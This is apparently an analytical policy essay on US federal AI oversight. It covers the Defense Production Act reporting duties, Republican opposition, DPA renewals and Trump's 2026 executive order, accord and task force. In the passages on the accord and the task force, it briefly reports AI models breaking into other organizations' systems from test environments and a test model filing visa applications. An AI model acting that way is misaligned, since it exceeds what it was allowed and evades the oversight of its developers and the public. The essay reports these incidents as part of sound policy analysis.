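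Mehra also raised an objection based on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to say so clearly when it gives an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about shifting the country's power plants away from coal. Requiring about 15 companies to fill in a questionnaire is minor by comparison, and the objection would be much stronger against licensing. Mehra said only that it was "not inconceivable" that courts would apply the doctrine to a president's order.

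She also thought a revised order could be lawful. She expected the courts to defer to Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. But he would have to show a direct connection to defense needs and focus on specific threats. That is a significant concession, because much of section 4.2 could have been rewritten to meet those conditions. She objected more to Biden's reasons for wanting the information than to a president's power to demand it.

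Several critics objected that there was no emergency. Senator Mike Rounds told Politico that "there's not a national emergency" on AI, and Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called AI "a reality, not an emergency". The objection is legally weak, because section 705 also applies in peacetime, but it is stronger politically, since many people think of the DPA as an emergency law and might reasonably be uneasy about using it for routine oversight.

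No court ruled on the reporting duties. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued in January 2024, but only to obtain records about why the administration had invoked the act. The leading developers had the best standing to challenge the duties, but most had signed the voluntary commitments, so they had little to gain from a public dispute with the White House.

### The campaign in Congress

Republicans in Congress began attacking the reporting duties within weeks. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the DPA inconsistent, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She pointed out that he had used it on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. Her complaint about his priorities was fair, but it did not show that the reporting duties were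 unlawful.

By late January, technology lobbyists and conservative activists had joined the campaign. On March 21, 2024, a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". The subcommittee's chair, the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, objected that developers would have to tell the government if they were even considering building new AI systems, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The interim thresholds, however, limited the requirement to the few developers planning very large training runs and to some makers of biological models.

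Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that the order was laying the groundwork for regulation. She also warned in *Huddleston Testimony* (Huddleston, 2024) against letting a rush to respond to worst-case scenarios block beneficial uses of AI. She was probably right about the groundwork, since one purpose of collecting test results is to find out whether stronger rules are necessary. The results might equally have shown that they were not. Not everyone on the full committee agreed with Mace, and The Washington Times (2024) described its members as divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

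Mace's side also argued that Congress had deliberately left AI alone. The opening statement in the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record describes a "measured first do no harm approach" and says that Congress had wisely not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. Gridlock doesn't explain why members who held this view passed no law on frontier models, because they did not want one.

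Rounds's opposition is even more informative, because he was one of the four hosts of Schumer's forums. He had heard Bengio, Russell and Bourgon explain the risk of losing control of AI seven weeks before Politico published his remark. He might have thought the risk was serious without being an emergency. But he also said that regulating AI was "not necessarily what the Defense Production Act was made for". If he was uncomfortable with mandatory reporting, that may help explain why the hosts' roadmap did not recommend mandatory testing.

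The campaign also suggests that Biden could not have obtained the same reporting duties from Congress, at least not quickly. Reporting was the mildest binding rule anyone had proposed for frontier models, yet lobbyists and senior House Republicans still opposed it. A bill would have needed Republican votes in both chambers. This supports the view that gridlock kept Congress from writing the duty into law after October 2023, though it has little bearing on earlier years, when nobody had proposed such a law.

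The critics did not get Congress to limit section 705 before Trump made the matter less urgent by revoking the order.

### Renewing the act

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. The last long renewal, in 2018, ran until September 30, 2025. Congress missed that deadline, and most of the act lapsed for several weeks. In November, Congress extended the act to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, it used the NDAA to extend the act again, to September 30, 2026.

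Congress then moved the date to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On December 5, the act was therefore still in force but was due to expire in six days unless Congress extended it again.

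A few sections of the act never expire, including the one on reviewing foreign investments, but section 705 does. Even if Trump had kept Biden's order, the government would have spent part of the fall of 2025 without the power under the act to demand reports from AI developers. Such a lapse is a serious weakness in using the DPA for permanent oversight.

The DPA Modernization Act would renew the law for longer, to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed adding an extension to the same date to another House bill. But the Modernization Act had no Senate companion as of mid-August, and Congress chose the short extension instead.

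The Modernization Act would preserve the power Biden used to require reports on AI training runs. It would allow the president to use Title I only in a declared emergency or disaster, but would put no such condition on demands for information. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer these demands from $10,000 to $100,000. The main new limit is a ban on using them to obtain sensitive personal information, which would not have affected the reports Biden required. The bill would also create a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defense.

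The Trump administration has meanwhile used the act very broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants, all from a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in 2025. These projects have a clearer basis in the act's text than AI reporting did, because Congress had explicitly included energy in the definition of national defense, but they also show how far presidents are willing to stretch the idea of a defense need. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (Cato Institute, 2026) that administrations of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

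## Other explanations, and the evidence of 2026

Gridlock and disbelief leave much unexplained, especially before 2023, when hardly anyone in Congress proposed a law and many officials never mentioned catastrophic risk. People who worked on AI policy have offered other reasons: AI had not yet done anything alarming, the government had too few technical experts, companies resisted rules, officials feared losing to China, and advocates were busy with bias and privacy. Some of these reasons are causes of the inattention or disbelief rather than alternatives to them.

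### Nothing alarming had happened yet

Policy did follow capability closely. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release, and within a year the Senate majority leader, a Judiciary panel and the White House were all working on frontier models. Senators could now try the technology for themselves, but the arguments about losing control of AI had changed little in that time. Stuart Russell had been making them in public for most of a decade before he made them to senators.

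This also helps explain why GPT-3 had so little effect on policy in 2020. OpenAI at first offered it only to approved developers, so few officials would have used it.

The main objection is that governments sometimes prepare for disasters they have never seen. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters across, although astronomers knew of none on course to hit the planet. But the danger had already been demonstrated in 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave marks about as wide as the Earth. Finding asteroids also costs companies nothing. Congress can therefore act on a remote danger when the evidence is visible and the remedy is cheap. A study of frontier AI would have been cheap too, but before ChatGPT most members had seen nothing comparable to the Jupiter impacts.

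### Too few people who understood the technology

Congress had its own technical advisers from 1974 to 1995 in the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 studies for committees, on subjects from acid rain to computing. The Republican majority elected in 1994 stopped funding it, partly to show that Congress could cut its own budget. Travis Moore, a former House aide who founded a program that places technologists in congressional offices, later said he had found only seven people with formal technical training among about 3,500 legislative staff.

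Members' own accounts support this. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, told *The New York Times* in March 2023 that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the chief dangers of AI would not come from evil robots with lasers for eyes. Members with technical backgrounds also sponsored a disproportionate share of the later bills. They include Obernolte, Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer, who started studying machine learning at a Virginia university while in office.

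Expertise did not reliably lead people to worry about catastrophe, though. Obernolte told his colleagues to worry about other things. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has taken over some of the Office of Technology Assessment's work, and its 2018 assessment of AI concentrated on cybersecurity, self-driving cars, criminal justice and finance. The Obama White House had plenty of experts in 2016, including a Princeton computer scientist who helped lead the work on its AI report, but it still put off dealing with the long-term risk. If the Office of Technology Assessment had survived, it might have told Congress about the risk earlier, but it could just as easily have reached the same conclusion as Obama's science council.

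Lack of expertise therefore explains Congress's conduct better than the White House's. It mostly explains why members paid little attention to the problem, since those with no technical staff had few ways of hearing about it.

### Industry opposition

Companies have helped to stop or weaken rules on frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive asked senators for licensing in May 2023, but in August 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, arguing that Congress should deal with the subject instead. It was easier for a company to support licensing in general than a specific bill that might pass. Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the California bill, and the governor vetoed it.

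But before 2023 nobody had proposed federal limits on frontier models, so lobbyists had no such proposal to oppose. The companies building the models were mostly small or had bigger worries, such as antitrust and privacy law. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 158 organizations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and more than 450 in 2023. The growth suggests that lobbyists were responding to Washington's interest in the issue rather than keeping it off the agenda. Technology companies could still have discouraged members of Congress from writing a bill to limit frontier models, but there is little evidence that they needed to.

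### Fear of losing to China

Officials have cited competition with China as a reason for restraint more consistently than any other. It appears in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI and in Trump's first-term guidance, and officials have continued to cite it as power has changed hands between the parties. In September 2026, Roll Call quoted Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China."

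The argument about competition with China has some force against a moratorium or a slow licensing process. If American companies stop and Chinese ones don't, the United States might lose a military advantage without making anyone much safer. It is a much weaker argument against asking companies what they are building, which delays nobody. Competition can even be a reason for some safety measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, which helps keep them out of China. Biden's chip export controls show that fear of China could also lead officials to accept large costs for American companies. So competition can explain why officials rejected particular rules, but not why they did so little to find out whether the risk was real.

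### A policy community focused on bias and privacy

Advocates who wanted Congress to regulate AI before 2023 mostly cared about harms other than catastrophe, and they had concrete examples. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. The test gave members very clear evidence of the problem, and nobody could run a similar one to find out whether a future machine would escape human control.

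The people most worried about catastrophic AI risk did little to press Congress on it. MIRI, for instance, spent most of its first two decades on technical research and made policy and public communication its main priorities only after ChatGPT's release. Without organized pressure from them, congressional staff who asked about the dangers of AI would have heard mainly about discrimination and surveillance.

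It is less clear that concern about bias crowded out concern about catastrophe. The two causes needed different experts and different laws, and Executive Order 14110 dealt with both. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the reverse claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more concerned about it but no less concerned about bias or misinformation. The participants were members of the public rather than officials with limited time, so the study is only weak evidence about policymaking. Still, it is more likely that too few people in Washington argued for taking catastrophic risk seriously than that others argued against it.

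### When presidents act alone

Political scientists have also studied when presidents use their own powers instead of waiting for Congress. William Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003) starts from the fact that a president moves first. An executive order takes effect at once, and it stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress passes a law against it, which the president can veto. Howell therefore expects a president to act alone when Congress won't pass what he wants and can't agree on how to stop him.

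Howell found that presidents issued more significant orders when the majorities in Congress were small and internally divided, but fewer when the other party controlled Congress. His evidence therefore only partly supports the popular idea that presidents issue more orders when Congress is gridlocked. Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower (2016) found that the effect of divided government depends on Congress's resources. Under divided government, presidents issued more orders before the 1940s, when Congress had few staff, and fewer once it had the staff and money to push back.

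Biden's position in 2023 fits parts of both findings. Both chambers had narrow majorities, so Congress was unlikely to overturn the order, and few members had the technical staff to contest it. Divided government should have made him more cautious, but he still issued the order. Under Howell's theory, a president can act before Congress has tried and failed to legislate. Biden only had to expect that Congress would neither write the reporting duty itself nor repeal it. Gridlock could therefore have left him free to act, even though his aides cited speed as their reason, but it does not explain why he wanted to act on AI.

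The theory fits the earlier years much less well. If Congress had been blocking something that presidents wanted, they should have used their own powers more, as they did freely on other subjects. Obama protected hundreds of thousands of young immigrants from deportation without a new law, Trump signed 220 executive orders in his first term, and Biden signed more than 100 in his first two years. None of these actions was aimed at catastrophic AI risk, which suggests that the subject was not among the three presidents' priorities.

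### The order Trump shelved and then signed

The events of 2026 are another test, because almost every official had heard the warnings by then. By May, the Trump administration was ready to put its plans for reviewing new models into an executive order.

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign an executive order the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on planes. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, who had earlier run AI policy at the White House. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow the industry down. Another source said that Trump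 "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted."

The draft was mild. Most of it told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems, and the part on AI developers was voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department) accept that a 90-day review before release would be a real drawback in a fast-moving race, and that the government might struggle to test so many models in time. They also worry that officials could favor some companies when choosing who gets early access. But they think an order is worth these drawbacks. They argue that without one, the government would still get access to models, but informally and without stable rules.

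Trump's advisers were divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the risk seriously and wanted the order signed. A few days earlier, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had asked for mandatory testing.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. One important difference is that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. It is unclear how much the shorter period mattered to Trump, or why he changed his mind.

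The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up the review in three steps. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads in deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners.

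Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Legally, this gives up very little, since a president had no such power. It was probably meant to reassure the companies and people like Sacks.

Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and did not use the Defense Production Act. He did not need the Act because he was instructing agencies and making companies an offer they could decline.

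| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' part | Mandatory reports | Voluntary access for the government |
| How the government identifies the models | Training compute, as a temporary measure | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| Main dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and an explicit disclaimer of licensing |

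One technical advantage of the 2026 order is that testing what a model can do will also catch efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. But the tests are secret and measure only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, meaning how a model itself behaves, to security against outside threats. It also lists gaps in the plan: major developers might decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and the order provides no new money.

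The same analysis mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, though it does not give the legal basis. The word "voluntary" is a little misleading, because a company that has seen the government make a rival withdraw a product may think it wise to accept the government's invitation.

### From a hoax to an accord

In September, warnings from people inside the AI companies made the risk of extinction a central issue in American politics. On September 14 Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" on social media and said the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a hoax, according to *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by RTL Today. He compared the warnings to those about climate change. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president,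 and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

On September 15 Johnson told reporters that companies could police themselves and slow down if they wanted to. But he also said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, disagreed with the president and rejected the word "hoax", though he too wanted the industry to write its own rules first, with Congress perhaps turning some into law later.

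On September 29, fifteen days after the hoax posts, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which represented Elon Musk's AI business. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed Biden's commitments in 2023, did not sign the accord.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that has attracted more attention than it deserves. It tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that the new term covers whatever existing law defines as AI, so the order changes no company's duties. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition to Congress. In the 2016 warnings, the term meant a system more capable than people, but the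 order doesn't use it that way.

The accord has more substance. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
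- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The clause on hacking was a response to real events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models, working from a test environment, got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

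The outside auditors and board committees in Trump's voluntary accord go beyond what companies promised in 2023, when they agreed to tests by outside experts but not to a review of their safety controls as a whole. Enforcement is no stronger than it was in 2023. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The signatories did accept that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

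### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he said it would coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, with three vice chairs.

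The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

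The task force was also planning a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but did not say how they would respond to either.

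In some ways this resembles the reporting that Biden required and Trump abolished, but it is narrower. Officials learn of incidents after they occur, whereas Biden's order also required companies to report planned training runs.

In early December the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. By December 31 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract.

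No statute requires the companies to meet the dates, which depend on their consent. Trump was right that some existing laws apply to AI companies, and the June order told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it might not apply to a company whose model escaped from a test by accident. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle sue a company that publicly promised an audit and didn't get one. The specific dates make such a case somewhat easier to bring than one over the vaguer promises of 2023.

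### Acting without believing

Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, yet his government acted on AI, and there are a few possible explanations. His posts denied that AI would destroy the world, but he could believe that and still worry about hackers, who were the subject of the June order. Other officials, such as Bessent, took the risks more seriously and had influence of their own. Trump also signed the accord five weeks before an election, at a time when, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), calls were mounting for tighter guardrails.

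Kenneth Lowande's *False Front* (2024) helps with the last of these. It argues that presidents often choose executive actions that let them claim credit for dealing with a problem, whether or not the actions do much about it. The order on terminology fits this description almost perfectly. The accord fits it in part, but a serious outside audit of a company's safety controls would be a real change. Whether the audits are serious depends largely on who the auditors are and what the companies let them see.

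Trump's stated disbelief seems to have limited the kind of action he would take. The steps he took were voluntary, and the mildest nearly failed because someone told him it might become mandatory. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May that this administration's policy would go no further than voluntary measures, and they have mostly been right in the six months since. The main exception is the demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model.

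This makes disbelief a weaker explanation for the complete inaction of earlier years. If a president who publicly mocks the idea of an AI takeover can ask companies to hire auditors, a president who merely thought general AI was decades away could have asked them for information. Obama's science council had recommended doing so.

### A stalled Congress in plain view

Congress stalled in 2026 even though nearly everyone was discussing the danger. On the morning of the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz, who by then chaired the Commerce Committee, said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a bill, and expected no markup before the election. Later that day, Cruz blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill, according to Belmore.

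These positions are consistent, since a senator can want one bill and oppose another, but they show why wide discussion doesn't produce a law by itself. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers divided both within and between parties. In late September, the only AI measure that seemed to have a chance before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

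Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, so divided government can't explain the stall. Trump's opposition to new rules probably contributed to it. His accord may also have somewhat reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate, because Republicans unsure about legislation could now say the companies were already acting. Howell's theory allows for this, since a president who acts first can settle for less than Congress might have demanded.

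The stall also complicates the argument that gridlock does not explain the earlier years. Even if members in 2016 or 2020 had been fully persuaded of the risk, gridlock might have stopped them from passing a binding law. But it may not be the reason nobody tried to write one.

### How far the comparison goes

The differences between 2026 and the years from 2016 to 2022 are large. Officials in 2026 were responding to models that had broken into real computer systems, while those in 2016 had only arguments and a few toy examples. The companies were richer and had far more lobbyists by 2026, and several states had passed laws, which gave the industry a reason to want a federal one. Republicans also held the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2026, which in the earlier period was true only in 2017 and 2018.

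The public had also grown more concerned about AI. The Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about it in 2021, and 52 percent were in 2023. A politician in 2026 could expect voters to care about AI, which would have seemed odd in 2016.

Trump's two terms allow a slightly closer comparison, because he disliked regulation in both. In his first term, his budget office set general AI aside as theoretical, and he asked AI developers for no safety promises. In his second, he asked for several, while voicing more open disbelief than before. His dislike of regulation therefore can't explain the difference. The models, the hacking incidents, the voters and many of his advisers had all changed between the two terms, and it is hard to tell from one president how much each change mattered.
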